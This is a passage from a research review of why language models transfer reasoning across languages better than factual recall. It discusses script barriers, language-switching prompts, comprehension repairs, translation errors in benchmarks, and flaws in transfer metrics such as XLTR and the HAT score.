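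Bandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that translation may have made some questions unfair. An obscure person or place often has no agreed spelling in another script, so a translator has to invent one, which may be ambiguous or wrong. They argue that this could distort the regression but not the experiment with names, which compares the same questions with and without help. That defence seems too strong. If a Japanese translation has garbled a Spanish name, supplying the Spanish name fixes the question, and this would help most with questions that cross scripts. The experiment would then show only that the model could answer a clear question, not that a change of script blocks its memory.

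*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the choice of language changed a model's answer. An ECLeKTic question in Japanese asks which company built the Preconsa district, with the name spelled phonetically in Japanese characters. When the model had to translate the question into English, it wrote "Prikon district" and found no answer. When it could choose a language, it inferred that the information was probably in Spanish, recovered the name Preconsa and answered that a company of the same name had built the district. The answer is correct, but because the district and the company share a name, a model could have guessed it from the recovered spelling without any stored information about the place.

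Bandarkar and colleagues also tried to teach models to recover names themselves. They had Gemini write questions in many languages, along with reasoning traces that consider what a strangely spelled name might originally have been. One Hungarian question asks when "Dzeelda" came out, and the trace identifies this as the video game series *Zelda*. Each model rewrote the traces in its own style so that training wouldn't also push it to imitate Gemini's. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the rewritten traces with LoRA, using 599 examples for GPT-OSS-120B and 387 for Qwen3-30B.

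The gains were modest. Qwen3-30B improved from 18.1% to 18.9% on ECLeKTic and from 25.6% to 26.0% on MultiLoKo. Bandarkar and colleagues report larger gains for questions that crossed scripts and for languages with less training text. Because the training examples taught a way of reasoning and none of the tested facts, the researchers take the gains as evidence that the barrier is partly one of retrieval. They suspect that reinforcement learning would teach this way of reasoning more effectively, but lacked the resources to try it.

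### Letting the model change language

A model can also be prompted to recall the fact in another language. Diskind and colleagues instructed models to translate the question, answer it in the new language and translate the answer back, and compared several ways of choosing that language. They wrote every instruction in the language of the question to avoid mixing languages in the prompt. The table gives the resulting accuracy on ECLeKTic.

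| How the model answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Directly, in the language of the question | 38.4% |
| After reasoning in the language of the question | 44.6% |
| After translating the question into English | 47.6% |
| After translating it into the fact's actual source language | 51.0% |
| After working out where the fact comes from and choosing a language | 53.1% |
| Reasoning 13 times in the language of the question, then selecting an answer | 50.6% |
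| Working out the origin and choosing a language 13 times, then selecting an answer | 59.3% |

Reasoning in the language of the question added about 6 points, and reasoning in a language the model chose added about 15. A single attempt in a chosen language did better than 13 attempts in the original language, which used far more computation, so extra computation doesn't explain the difference. Switching language improved results for all six models tested, including GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.1 Fast.

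These gains are much larger than those from restoring a name, and they occurred for questions in every script. Averaged over the languages, choosing a language raised accuracy from 42.5% to 55.4% on questions in the Latin alphabet and from 32.7% to 50.0% on the others. The gap between the two groups nearly halved, as one would expect if script were part of the problem. But Latin-script questions also gained almost 13 points, so script is not the whole problem. In one of these questions, an Italian speaker asks where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his degree. His name is the same in Italian, English and Spanish. The model named the University of Buenos Aires when reasoning in English, a sensible guess for an Argentine lawyer, but correctly named the National University of La Plata when reasoning in Spanish.

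Diskind and colleagues found nearly the same gains on CLIKE, a set of general facts that appear in Wikipedia in every language tested. Accuracy rose from 54.6% for direct answers to 62.1% with reasoning in the language of the question and 70.4% with reasoning in a chosen language. These facts were available to the models in the language of the question, so separate storage does not easily explain why the models failed to retrieve them. Models evidently fail to recall many facts from their training data, and changing the language of reasoning can help.

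They also had the model answer in several languages within a single response. In 99% of cases, its answer stayed the same after the first switch, so the extra languages used more compute without adding knowledge. Separate attempts worked better because each could start fresh.

Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, an earlier version of *When Language Shapes Thought*, found much smaller effects from a lighter intervention. They reversed the direction of most studies by asking multiple-choice questions about Chinese, Korean and Arabic knowledge in English translation. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, for example, answered 78.1% of the Korean questions correctly in Korean but 67.6% in English. The other models usually did better in the original language too, although Llama and Mistral did better in English on the Arabic questions.

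Kang and Kim then added a sentence telling the model to think in the language of the knowledge and answer in English. Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of model and language, but by only 0.1 to 3.2 points, with an average of 1.3. Gemini's score on the Korean questions in English reached 69.3%, still almost nine points below its score in Korean. Telling a model to think in English about questions in Chinese, Korean or Arabic slightly lowered its accuracy in every case.

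The two sets of results are compatible, because Diskind and colleagues made the model write out its work in the other language, while Kang and Kim mostly just told their models to think in it. Kang and Kim's models nearly always wrote entirely in English, so there is little sign that the instruction changed much about how they worked. The one clear exception was Gemini, which wrote most of its reasoning about the Chinese questions in Chinese, and this case also had the largest gain. This is only one case, but it suggests that a model has to write in the language for the language to make much difference.

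Kang and Kim also tried to build the habit into a model by continued pretraining. They trained a 70-billion-weight Llama model on 100,000 Korean statements about Korean culture. The statements did not directly concern the test questions. The model's accuracy on the Korean questions in English was 62.9% after this training, and 64.5% when each training statement began with "Let's think in Korean". Training on English translations of the statements gave 64.6%. These differences are under two points and come from one model, so the result is only suggestive.

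### How much of the gap better access can explain

When a model answers correctly after a hint that doesn't contain the answer, the fact was usually already in the model. There are enough consistent gains of this kind to make it clear that some failures across languages are retrieval failures, but it is much less clear how many are.

Accuracy on these benchmarks stays low whatever help the model gets. In Bandarkar and colleagues' experiment, the best model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly when the script matched and it had the original name. The access account doesn't cover facts that a model never learned in any language, so low accuracy doesn't refute it. But it does mean that a model's wrong answers involve both facts it can't reach and facts it doesn't have, in unknown proportions.

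The best evidence that the unreachable share is large comes from the upper limits that Diskind and colleagues calculated. The model scored 59.3% when it had to select one answer, and 81.7% when a question counted as answered if at least one of 13 attempts in chosen languages was right. The higher figure probably overstates what the model knows, as the researchers warn, because 13 attempts give it more chances to guess correctly. Thirteen attempts in the language of the question reached 71.6% by the same standard, so repetition accounts for most of the apparent gain.

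Some wrong answers arise after recall. *PolyFact* (2026) describes a common failure in languages that share a script with English: the model gives the right answer, but in English. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) reports that models process facts in a language-independent form through most of their layers, and that errors often arise in the last few, where the model converts the answer into a particular language. In both cases the model has already retrieved the fact, so better retrieval would not help.

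Successful retrieval doesn't show where the fact was stored. Goldman and colleagues point out that a model might pass their test by representing knowledge independently of language, or by internally translating from the language in which it learned the fact. The model that recalled Stiglitz's university only in Spanish could have had a shared record of it or a Spanish one, and switching to Spanish would help in both cases. In the regression, language added nothing beyond script, which favours a shared record, at least among languages that share a script.

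To separate the two, researchers have to control which language the model learns a fact in. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* does this for English and Persian. It found that little factual knowledge transferred, and the difference in script is one suspected cause.

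## The view that understanding the question sets the limit

Bandarkar and colleagues found that a model's reading-comprehension score in the language of the question predicted correct factual answers better than script did. Kang and colleagues (2025; revised version at ACL 2026) argue that most failures of multilingual reasoning also come from misunderstanding the question. They think a model can reason roughly equally well whatever language the question is in, because it does most of that reasoning in English, but that its understanding of the question varies by language.

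One of their examples is a Korean problem about how much shorter a candle gets between 1 pm and 5 pm if it burns down by 2 centimetres every hour. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model they tested, generated its reasoning in English, with "matchstick" in place of "candle" and "every minute" in place of "every hour". It then multiplied 240 minutes by 2 centimetres and got 480, followed by a comment that this seemed like a lot. The multiplication is correct, but the answer should be 8 centimetres.

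If misreadings like this cause most of the gap between languages, telling the model in English what the question means should close most of that gap, on hard problems as well as easy ones. Extra training in a language the model understands poorly should also bring its reasoning in that language close to its reasoning in English.

### Repairing the start and the end

Kang and colleagues divide the model's work into three stages. The model first understands the question, which in practice means putting it into English near the start of its reasoning trace. It then reasons in English and finally replies in the language of the question. An error at any stage could produce a wrong answer in Swahili.

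The experiments covered OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and four sizes of Qwen3 in ten languages. The easiest test, Polymath-Low, has 125 school-level word problems in each language, and its harder versions go up to competition mathematics. The experiments also included science and engineering questions from MMLU-ProX-Lite, a multilingual exam.

To repair the first stage, they began the model's trace with a sentence stating how it understands the question, followed by the dataset's English version of the question, and let the model continue. The prompt still contained the Swahili question. The traces were already almost entirely in English without this addition, so it did not change the language of reasoning and only ensured that the reasoning started from an accurate reading of the question.

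To correct errors in the last stage, they took the answer from the model's reasoning trace instead of its reply. This recovers the correct answer when the model solves the problem but garbles the result in Swahili. The table gives the percentage of Polymath-Low problems that Qwen3-4B solved.

| Language | No help | Answer taken from the trace | English version supplied | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
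| English | 96.5 | 96.0 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| German | 88.0 | 87.5 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| Korean | 90.7 | 89.6 | 93.1 | 92.8 |
| Bengali | 83.2 | 82.9 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Telugu | 69.9 | 70.9 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| Swahili | 29.3 | 31.7 | 88.0 | 90.1 |
| Average of all ten | 81.1 | 81.1 | 91.9 | 92.2 |

Supplying the English version tripled accuracy in Swahili, while reading the answer from the trace changed almost nothing. The English problems have been public for years, but the model's recognising them probably explains little of the gain. It still solved 85.3% of the problems when GPT-4.1 translated the Swahili questions back into English, and a fresh translation rarely matches the published wording.

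### Dividing up the gap

The gap for a language is the model's score in its best language minus its score in that one. For Swahili it is 96.5 − 29.3, or 67.2 points. Dividing the gap between the stages takes some care, because a repair may be worth more or less depending on whether the other is already in place. Kang and colleagues therefore average over the two possible orders, a method known as a Shapley decomposition:

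$$\phi_U = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_U - S_0) + (S_{UT} - S_T)\big]$$

Here $S_0$ is the score with no help, $S_U$ the score with the English version supplied, $S_T$ the score with the answer taken from the trace, and $S_{UT}$ the score with both. The first bracket is the gain from supplying the English version first, and the second is the gain from supplying it after taking the answer from the trace. For Swahili these are 58.7 and 58.4 points, so understanding accounts for their average, 58.55 of the 67.2 points. The same calculation attributes 2.25 points to generation, and the remaining 6.4 go to reasoning.

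The result for German is quite different. The gap is only 8.5 points, and supplying the English version recovers 1.85 of them. Generation contributes nothing, which leaves 6.65 points, or 78% of the gap, attributed to reasoning. But Kang and colleagues never measured reasoning failures directly. The reasoning share is whatever the two repairs fail to fix, including flaws in the test, so it doesn't show that the model reasons badly about German questions.

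Understanding accounted for the largest share of the gap for most models and tests when Kang and colleagues combined the languages. They weighted each language by the size of its gap, so the combined figure mostly describes the weakest languages. For example, Swahili and Telugu make up about 61% of Qwen3-4B's total gap on Polymath-Low. They acknowledge that understanding matters less in languages with plenty of training text.

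The results were similar on competition-level problems, where the English version raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy in Swahili from 28.8% to 50.4%, close to its 53.9% in English. This is better evidence for shared reasoning than the results on school problems, because reasoning is more likely to fail on competition problems.

Comparing models of different sizes also helps. These are the percentages of Polymath-Low problems solved.

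| Model | English | Swahili | Swahili, English version supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 | 7.2 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.5 | 29.3 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3 | 61.3 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.2 | 73.3 | 92.0 |

As model size increased from 4 to 14 billion parameters, English scores stayed flat and Swahili scores rose by 44 points. When the models were given the English version of the questions, Swahili scores rose by only 4 points. The larger models evidently improved mostly at understanding Swahili.

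### Translation quality and accuracy

If the first stage amounts to translation, models that translate a language well should reason well about questions in it. Kang and colleagues had five models translate sentences from each language into English, and GPT-4.1 graded the translations from 0 to 100. The grades had a correlation of 0.951 with each model's Polymath-Low accuracy in the same language, divided by its accuracy in its best language.

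A model may be worse at everything in a language that is scarce in its training text, so this correlation could arise even if translation played no part. *TAPO* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author, Shujian Huang, with Hu and colleagues' paper, looked at individual problems. Its researchers took school problems that Qwen2.5-3B solved more than 90% of the time in English and ran each non-English version 100 times. The model solved problems more often when it translated them better, with a correlation of 0.583, so translation quality accounts for about a third of the variation between problems. Asking the model to translate first helped only slightly, because it translated badly. Giving it a translation by Gemini helped much more.

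Huang and colleagues also found that a model can improve without understanding more. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on Swahili mathematics, and its accuracy on Swahili school problems rose from 12.95% to 38.95%. In one problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and the task is to find the total. The trained model wrote about 2 cages for birds and half as much space for pet birds, but still gave the correct answer, 3.

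Poor comprehension might do more damage to factual questions than to arithmetic, which would give this view its own explanation of why recall transfers less well. A model can evidently solve a word problem it has badly misread if it still gets the numbers and the relation between them right, but it can't say who founded a monastery if it misreads the monastery's name. Kang and colleagues kept only five technical subjects from MMLU-ProX-Lite to avoid factual recall, so their results can't test this idea.

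Huang and colleagues then rewarded the model for good translations as well as correct answers. Accuracy in Swahili, which the model understood poorly, rose to 49.0%, compared with 40.9% when the model still translated first but was rewarded only for correct answers. In French and Russian, which the model already read well, accuracy fell by one or two points.

### Translating only some of the questions

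Kang and colleagues also tried to detect misunderstandings as they happen. They labelled a question as misunderstood if the model missed it unaided but solved it when given the English version. They trained a small classifier to predict this label from the model's internal state at the end of its trace. When the classifier flagged a question, GPT-4.1 translated it and the model tried again.

This selective translation raised Qwen3-4B's average on Polymath-Low from 81.1% to 88.0% while translating 19.3% of the questions, compared with 89.4% when all of them were translated. The classifier flagged 86.4% of the Swahili questions and 1.6% of the English ones, so it largely identified the language that needed help. On the science and engineering questions the gain was smaller, from 72.7% to 74.3%, and gpt-oss-20b gained almost nothing. The labels are also imperfect because the models' answers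 vary between attempts. A model may miss a question and later solve it by luck, which the method counts as a misunderstanding.

In *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, Kang and Kim (2026), who are from Kang and colleagues' team and are not the pair who told models to think in Korean, taught the model to request a translation itself. They added tests in Yoruba and Zulu, where Qwen3-4B solved only 8.5% and 8.0% of the Polymath-Low problems. When every question was translated, it solved 78.4% and 88.5%. They also trained the model with ordinary GRPO on mathematics questions in Arabic, Thai and Swahili, without a translator. This practice at reasoning did not teach it the languages it couldn't read. It solved 11.2% of the problems in Yoruba and 6.7% in Zulu, and its Swahili score fell slightly.

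### Arabic and Hebrew

All these models write out their reasoning in English. Hu and colleagues tested the same idea on models that had to answer immediately, without a reasoning trace in which to translate the question. They wanted to explain why English training had transferred so poorly to Arabic and Hebrew.

Each model was weak in the languages that were rare in its pretraining text, and the results for BLOOMZ suggest that script does not explain the weakness. BLOOMZ transferred poorly to German and Hebrew. German is closely related to English and shares its alphabet, but BLOOM's developers do not list it among the pretraining languages, though they do list Arabic. LLaMA-2's pretraining text had the reverse pattern, with a relatively large amount of German and hardly any Arabic.

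To check this, Hu and colleagues used versions of the same models that other developers had trained further in Arabic or Hebrew. For Arabic they compared LLaMA-2 with three descendants of it, one with supervised fine-tuning in Arabic, one with continued pretraining, and one with both. For Hebrew they compared Mistral with two versions of DictaLM 2.0, which has continued pretraining in Hebrew. They measured transfer from English on the arithmetic, symbolic and logical questions and averaged the three results.

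Transfer was very low in the original models and rose sharply in all the further-trained versions. For Hebrew it passed 95%, about the level of the languages where transfer had worked from the start.

One weakness of the experiment is that Hu and colleagues did not choose the extra training data. If it included reasoning exercises in Hebrew, the improvement would not come from comprehension alone. They also had only one family of models for each language. Still, the Arabic and Hebrew models came from different developers and improved in the same way, so it would be odd if reasoning exercises explained every case.

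### German, French and the test itself

Comprehension explains the gaps in Swahili, Zulu and Hebrew well, but it leaves most of the German gap unexplained. Errors in the test questions and their scoring may account for a good part of the German gap. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) checked MGSM, the set of translated school problems used in Polymath-Low. One German problem should have asked how many girls are not in the girl scouts, but the "not" was missing. The usual scoring program for MGSM also misread numbers such as 2.000, the French and German way of writing two thousand.

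Correcting the questions and the scoring mostly eliminated the gaps in widely used languages. GPT-5 had scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English, and the difference fell to 1.2. For gpt-oss-20b, which Kang and colleagues also tested, the German gap shrank from 5.6 points to 0.8, but the Swahili gap only shrank from 22.0 to 18.4.

The corrections may inflate the models' scores somewhat, because Peter and colleagues mainly rewrote questions that strong models had failed and then checked that models could solve the new versions. But in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) also found that translation errors lower measured accuracy, even after accounting for whether a model can solve the English original.

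Bad translations also complicate Kang and colleagues' main experiment, because the English version would help whether the translated question was faulty or the model had misunderstood a good translation. But they can't explain the Swahili results, because GPT-5 solved 95.2% of the uncorrected Swahili problems, so the text was good enough for a model that could read Swahili.

### Missing facts and finished models

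Poor comprehension is a weaker explanation for missing facts. Hu and colleagues' models often failed a question but answered it correctly once the prompt supplied the facts in the same language, so they had understood the question. Restoring garbled names, which removes one kind of misreading, helped Bandarkar and colleagues' models only slightly.

The finding that generation hardly matters may not extend to facts either. Kang and colleagues' problems have a number, a short expression or a letter as the answer, which a model can copy from its reasoning trace into a reply in any language. An answer such as a person's name has to be spelled in the right script. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites separate work that attributes errors to this final step, in which a model solves the task but then expresses the answer badly in the language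 of the question.

Their own results illustrate how much reasoning is available in a finished model. They gave Qwen3-4B 70 competition problems, with 16 attempts at each. It solved 84.3% of them at least once in ten non-English languages, compared with 92.9% in English. But it mostly reasoned in English, and it produced a complete solution in the user's language for only 17.9%.

None of this shows what English fine-tuning contributed. Kang and colleagues compared languages within finished models, whose training had already mixed many languages and kinds of task. They can tell where a Swahili answer goes wrong, but the ability that remains in Swahili might come from English fine-tuning, multilingual fine-tuning or pretraining. Kwon, Jang and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of such studies in *Isolating the Language Shell*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pretrained,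 on about 7,200 Korean school problems with English solutions, and its score on the Korean version of Polymath-Low rose from 64.8% to 88.8%.

So English reasoning examples can help a great deal in Korean, a language the model already read fairly well. But the questions were in Korean, so the training may have improved comprehension along with reasoning. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to fine-tune a model only in English and test it in Korean before and after, with and without the English version of each question. If comprehension sets the limit, English training should raise the scores when the English version is supplied, but the gap between those scores and the scores without it should remain.

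## Whether the two kinds of task were compared fairly

All three explanations start from the observation that reasoning transfers better than recall. Hu and colleagues found this by comparing transfer ratios (XLTR) between tasks that differed in more than the need for recall. Their reasoning questions had four answer options and their StrategyQA questions had two, and a model gets more questions right in English when the prompt supplies the facts. Both differences affect XLTR, so the scoring alone might produce some of the gap between reasoning and recall.

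### Lucky answers in English

XLTR corrects for lucky guesses in the target language but not in the source language. It counts every correct English answer as something the model could transfer to Chinese, but on a yes/no test many correct English answers are lucky guesses, with nothing to transfer. The calculation below, which estimates the size of this effect, is this reference's own analysis.

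Let $k$ be the share of questions whose answer the model really knows and $g$ the chance that a guess is right. The model's English accuracy is then $k + (1-k)g$. Suppose that transfer is perfect, so the model also knows those answers in Chinese, and that it guesses afresh on everything else. It will get $k + (1-k)g^2$ of the questions right in both languages, and the XLTR formula gives

$$\text{XLTR} = \frac{\dfrac{k+(1-k)g^2}{k+(1-k)g} - g}{1-g} = \frac{k}{k+(1-k)g}$$

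This is the share of correct English answers that the model did not get by chance. Even with perfect transfer, XLTR can't be expected to exceed it.

A model that knows the answers to 40 of 100 yes/no questions in English and guesses the other 60 gets about 70 right, 30 of them by luck. If everything it knows transfers to Chinese, it gets the same 40 right there, plus about 15 of the 30 it guessed correctly in English. That is 55 of the 70, which gives an XLTR of 0.57. With four options and 90% accuracy in English, the model knows nearly 87 of the 100 answers and gets only about three right by luck, so the ceiling is 0.96.

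| English accuracy | Ceiling, yes/no | Ceiling, four options | Ceiling, eight options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 85% | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Hu and colleagues chart their accuracies without printing the values, but they trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat to reach at least 85% on each task. At that accuracy, the ceiling on the transfer ratio for KFRD is 0.94 or higher, which leaves room for the very high ratios they report. For StrategyQA, 85% accuracy would give a ceiling of 0.82, and the model probably scored below 85% when it had to recall the facts itself. When Geva and colleagues introduced the dataset, people answered about 87% of the questions correctly and the best model about 66%. If LLaMA-2-7B-Chat got 85% when given the facts and 70% without them, perfect transfer in both conditions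 would still produce ratios of 0.82 and 0.57.

Hu and colleagues tested the same questions with and without the facts, and measured transfer rose steadily as they supplied more. This answers many other doubts, but not the one about scoring. Each extra fact probably raises English accuracy, which raises the ceiling on the transfer score, so the score could rise steadily even if transfer did not change.

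Their results on QASC are harder to dismiss. Transfer improved there too when the model had the facts, and lucky guesses could explain only a small gap between the conditions. QASC questions have eight options, so the ceiling is already 0.86 at 50% accuracy and rises only to 0.98 at 90%.

By the same algebra, if the model carries over only a share $p$ of what it knows, XLTR equals $p$ times the ceiling. We can therefore correct a reported ratio by dividing it by its ceiling, which gives $p$. In the earlier hypothetical yes/no test, with 85% accuracy in English, XLTR was 0.55 and the ceiling was 0.82, so the model carried over about two thirds of what it knew.

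### Guesses that agree across languages

The ceiling depends on guesses in the two languages being independent, and often they won't be. A model that doesn't know an answer may lean towards "yes" in every language. Suppose it knows the answers to 40 of the 100 questions in both languages and always says yes to the other 60, and yes is correct for half of those. It guesses the same 30 correctly in Chinese as in English, so its XLTR is 1. If it always guessed yes in English and no in Chinese, it would get those 30 wrong in Chinese, and its XLTR would be 0.14. In both cases it transfers everything it knows and scores 70% in each language.

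A model may guess the same answer across languages without having a habit of saying yes. It may have only a vague association between Genghis Khan and large numbers of descendants, which may be enough to lead it to the same answer in every language. Whether that association counts as knowledge depends partly on how knowledge is defined.

Accuracy in the target language is more informative than XLTR on this point. If transfer were perfect and half the guesses in each language were right, accuracy would be the same in Chinese as in English, even if the model guessed right on different questions. A drop from 70% to 60% on yes/no questions would be a real loss, because the share of questions the model knows would have fallen from 40% to 20%.

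### Answers the model is only half sure of

Real models don't divide questions neatly into known and unknown. Asked the same thing ten times, a model may get it right six times. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, call the fraction of correct attempts the pass rate, and define perfect transfer as having, on average, the same pass rate in both languages. They then show that the ordinary transfer score, which Goldman and colleagues used for ECLeKTic, can fall well below 1 under perfect transfer. If $S$ is the pass rate in the source language, the score is

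$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[S^2]}{\mathbb{E}[S]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over questions. When pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this comes to one third divided by one half, or 0.67. The lucky-guess ceiling is a special case, with some questions at a pass rate of 1 and the rest at the chance rate. The general version also applies to open-ended questions, where nobody can score by picking blindly from a list. Fact tests such as ECLeKTic therefore have the same flaw.

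This distortion affects the comparison between GPT-OSS-120B, which had an ECLeKTic transfer score of 61, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, which scored 53.5. On questions with the same pass rate in the source language, the two models did about equally well in the other languages. The larger model scored higher because it answered more questions reliably in the source language.

Bajpai and colleagues propose a replacement, the Hardness Adjusted Transfer (HAT) score. They ask each question ten times in each language and fit a straight line through the origin that predicts the pass rate in the target languages from the pass rate in the source language. The score is the slope of this line. With a single attempt per question, it would equal the ordinary transfer score. Ten attempts remove most of the problem, but in the example with evenly spread pass rates, perfect transfer would still score about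 0.95.

They computed it for twenty models on three benchmarks. These are the averages, in percent, split by whether the source and target languages share a script.

| Benchmark | Same script | Different script |
|---|---|---|
| ECLeKTic (stored facts) | 79.1 | 61.7 |
| MGSM, corrected version (school mathematics) | 89.6 | 89.1 |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite (technical and academic exam questions) | 79.0 | 80.9 |

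Facts still transfer less well than reasoning on a better measure, but mostly between languages with different scripts. Facts transferred 27 points worse than school mathematics when the script changed and about 10 points worse when it didn't. Within a script, they transferred as well as the exam questions. This fits Bandarkar and colleagues' account better than a general rule that each language has its own store of facts. The averages are rough, with margins of 10 to 15 points each, but the 17-point difference between scripts on ECLeKTic is well outside its margin of 7.

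Newer models also have higher median HAT scores than older ones on the reasoning-heavy tests, at 0.97 versus 0.90 on the mathematics and 0.93 versus 0.75 on the exam questions. Bajpai and colleagues found no such improvement on ECLeKTic. They acknowledge that contamination may explain some of the difference. The mathematics and exam questions are public and popular, and a model that saw them during training would appear to transfer well.

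Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, argue that uncertainty explains most of the factual gap between languages. One of their questions, from a Hindi article, asks when the organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded (1992). Gemini 2.5 Flash answers correctly and with high confidence in Hindi, but its answers in other languages scatter on either side of 1992. If it had no access to the fact in those languages, its guesses should not centre on the correct year.

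To check this more widely, they took ten answers per question from each of five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and measured the distance between the average answer in the source language and the average in the other languages. The distance shrank steadily as they averaged more answers. They estimate that about 90% of ECLeKTic questions show this kind of scatter rather than a consistent error. Combining several answers raised transfer scores by up to 12 points.

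The 90% is probably too high. For ECLeKTic, Piratla and colleagues averaged the answers from all eleven target languages, so correct answers in Spanish and French could hide a consistent error in Japanese. Their main point still matters for the comparison. A model that gives the right year half the time in Hebrew has the fact in some usable form, but a test with one attempt per language will often record a failure to transfer. Such a test will rarely understate the ability of a model that does three-digit addition with close to 100% accuracy after fine-tuning.

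### Few questions, extra clues and shared digits

At 70% English accuracy, XLTR on StrategyQA uses only 160 of the 228 test questions. The 95% margin of error for an XLTR of 0.57 on these yes/no questions is about 0.13 either way, compared with about 0.02 for an XLTR of 0.96 on a KFRD part with 500 questions and 90% accuracy. The differences in XLTR between supplying one fact, two facts and all of them may be smaller than the StrategyQA margin, so results from a single language can't establish the trend. Finding the trend in nine languages helps, but less than nine separate experiments would, because all nine use translations of the same 228 questions.

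Supplying the facts also shows the model which facts matter, so the experiment can't show whether the model lacks those facts in Polish or can't work out in Polish which ones to look for. The second problem would be a failure of reasoning. Geva and colleagues' dataset includes a written breakdown of each question into steps, so researchers could supply the steps without the facts and see how much of the gap remains.

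KFRD has a weakness of its own that makes reasoning look easier to transfer. The numbers in its arithmetic questions are written in digits that most languages share, and the wrong options are random numbers. For example, a model given 11 and 645 has to choose among 595, 536, 771 and 656. Only 656 results from a basic operation on the two numbers, so a model could pick it without reading the word for "addition", whatever the language.

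This can't fully explain the results, because transfer was also high on the symbolic and logical questions, which consist mostly of words. The models also did badly in Arabic and Hebrew on average across the three parts, so they evidently relied on the language to some extent. But the arithmetic results are weak evidence that a model can carry over a rule stated in words to another language.

### Learning how to answer

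LLaMA-2-7B-Chat scored at chance before fine-tuning, so Hu and colleagues infer that most of its later ability in other languages came from transfer. But the model may already have been able to compare three children with sixteen in Chinese, and done badly on the test because it had to answer immediately with only "yes" or "no". In that case, English fine-tuning would have taught it the answer format.

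Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested whether fine-tuning adds knowledge that passes between languages or only fits a model to the task. They fine-tuned seven models with LoRA on 4,800 reading-comprehension questions in six Arabic dialects. Each question came with a passage and four options, and the model had to reply with a single digit from 1 to 4. They then tested the models on unseen questions in three other Semitic languages (Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese) and three non-Semitic ones (Japanese, Korean and French).

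If Arabic training passed on linguistic knowledge, the Semitic languages should have gained most. In GPT-OSS-120B, Hebrew gained 44 points, but Amharic, which is also Semitic, gained only 22, less than French (33) or Korean (32). Across all seven models, a low initial score was the best predictor of a gain, and after controlling for that, the Semitic languages gained about 8 points less than the others.

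They also ran five of the models without fine-tuning but let them reason in writing before answering. The table gives average accuracy over the six languages.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After Arabic fine-tuning | Written reasoning, no fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.3% | 78.8% | 86.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.5% | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 75.2% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 84.0% | 83.3% |
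| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.2% | 90.5% | 87.5% |

Haj Ahmed and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and written reasoning both help a model express what it can already do. Their most convincing evidence is the scores before fine-tuning. GPT-OSS-120B scored far below Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which got 72.8% with about a thirtieth as many weights. The larger model probably didn't understand French that much worse, and its score of 96% in French with written reasoning confirms this.

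The argument from similar gains is weaker. Writing out the steps gives a model more computation as well as a format that suits it better, so two methods may produce similar improvements for different reasons. Nearly all the evidence comes from the two GPT-OSS models, because the other five had little room to improve. The relation between low starting scores and large gains is also partly a ceiling effect, since a model at 90% can't improve by 33 points. The study had only 100 questions per language. Every prompt also included a fixed instruction in Arabic, so some of the gain may come from learning to follow that instruction.

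Fine-tuning also didn't remove the differences between languages. GPT-OSS-120B reached 91% in French but 52% in Amharic, and written reasoning raised the Amharic score only to 61%. Learning the format let the model use its ability to read Amharic, but that ability was limited to begin with, as Kang and colleagues' account would predict.

The format objection can't easily explain the gap Hu and colleagues found between StrategyQA with and without facts, because the answer is yes or no in both conditions. It is a stronger objection to their claim about KFRD, where it offers another explanation for the near-perfect transfer. A few dozen weight updates may have taught the model to reply with a letter from A to D, which works in every language, and so revealed reasoning that it had already learned separately in each one. In that case, high transfer would show only that the languages share an answer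 format, not that they share any mechanism for reasoning.

Hu and colleagues' MMLU check, which gave them little reason to worry about overfitting, also bears on the format objection. Training on each part of KFRD raised the MMLU score by a few points, although sums and logic puzzles about invented names teach nothing about law or biology. KFRD and MMLU both use four-option questions, so a better grasp of the format is a natural explanation for part of the rise, but not all of it, because training on StrategyQA, which has yes/no answers, raised the score most.

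### What a fair comparison would need

The cleanest comparison would use the same questions for both kinds of task and change only where the models get the facts. Researchers could use Gao and colleagues' invented places and ask which of ten lies on the same continent as Tempest Hollow. One group of models would get the necessary facts in the prompt, and another would learn them during fine-tuning in English, along with the translated names. Both groups would have to make the same comparison and choose among the same ten options. The places don't exist, so no model could have learned about them from Chinese text.

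Training would continue until both groups did equally well in English. Each question would need perhaps ten attempts per language, and the analysis would use pass rates, as the HAT score does. Researchers who prefer to select questions that a model already answers reliably in English should select them with one batch of attempts and measure transfer with another. Otherwise the selection will include some questions that the model answered correctly by luck, and its score on those will tend to fall in any language, including English.

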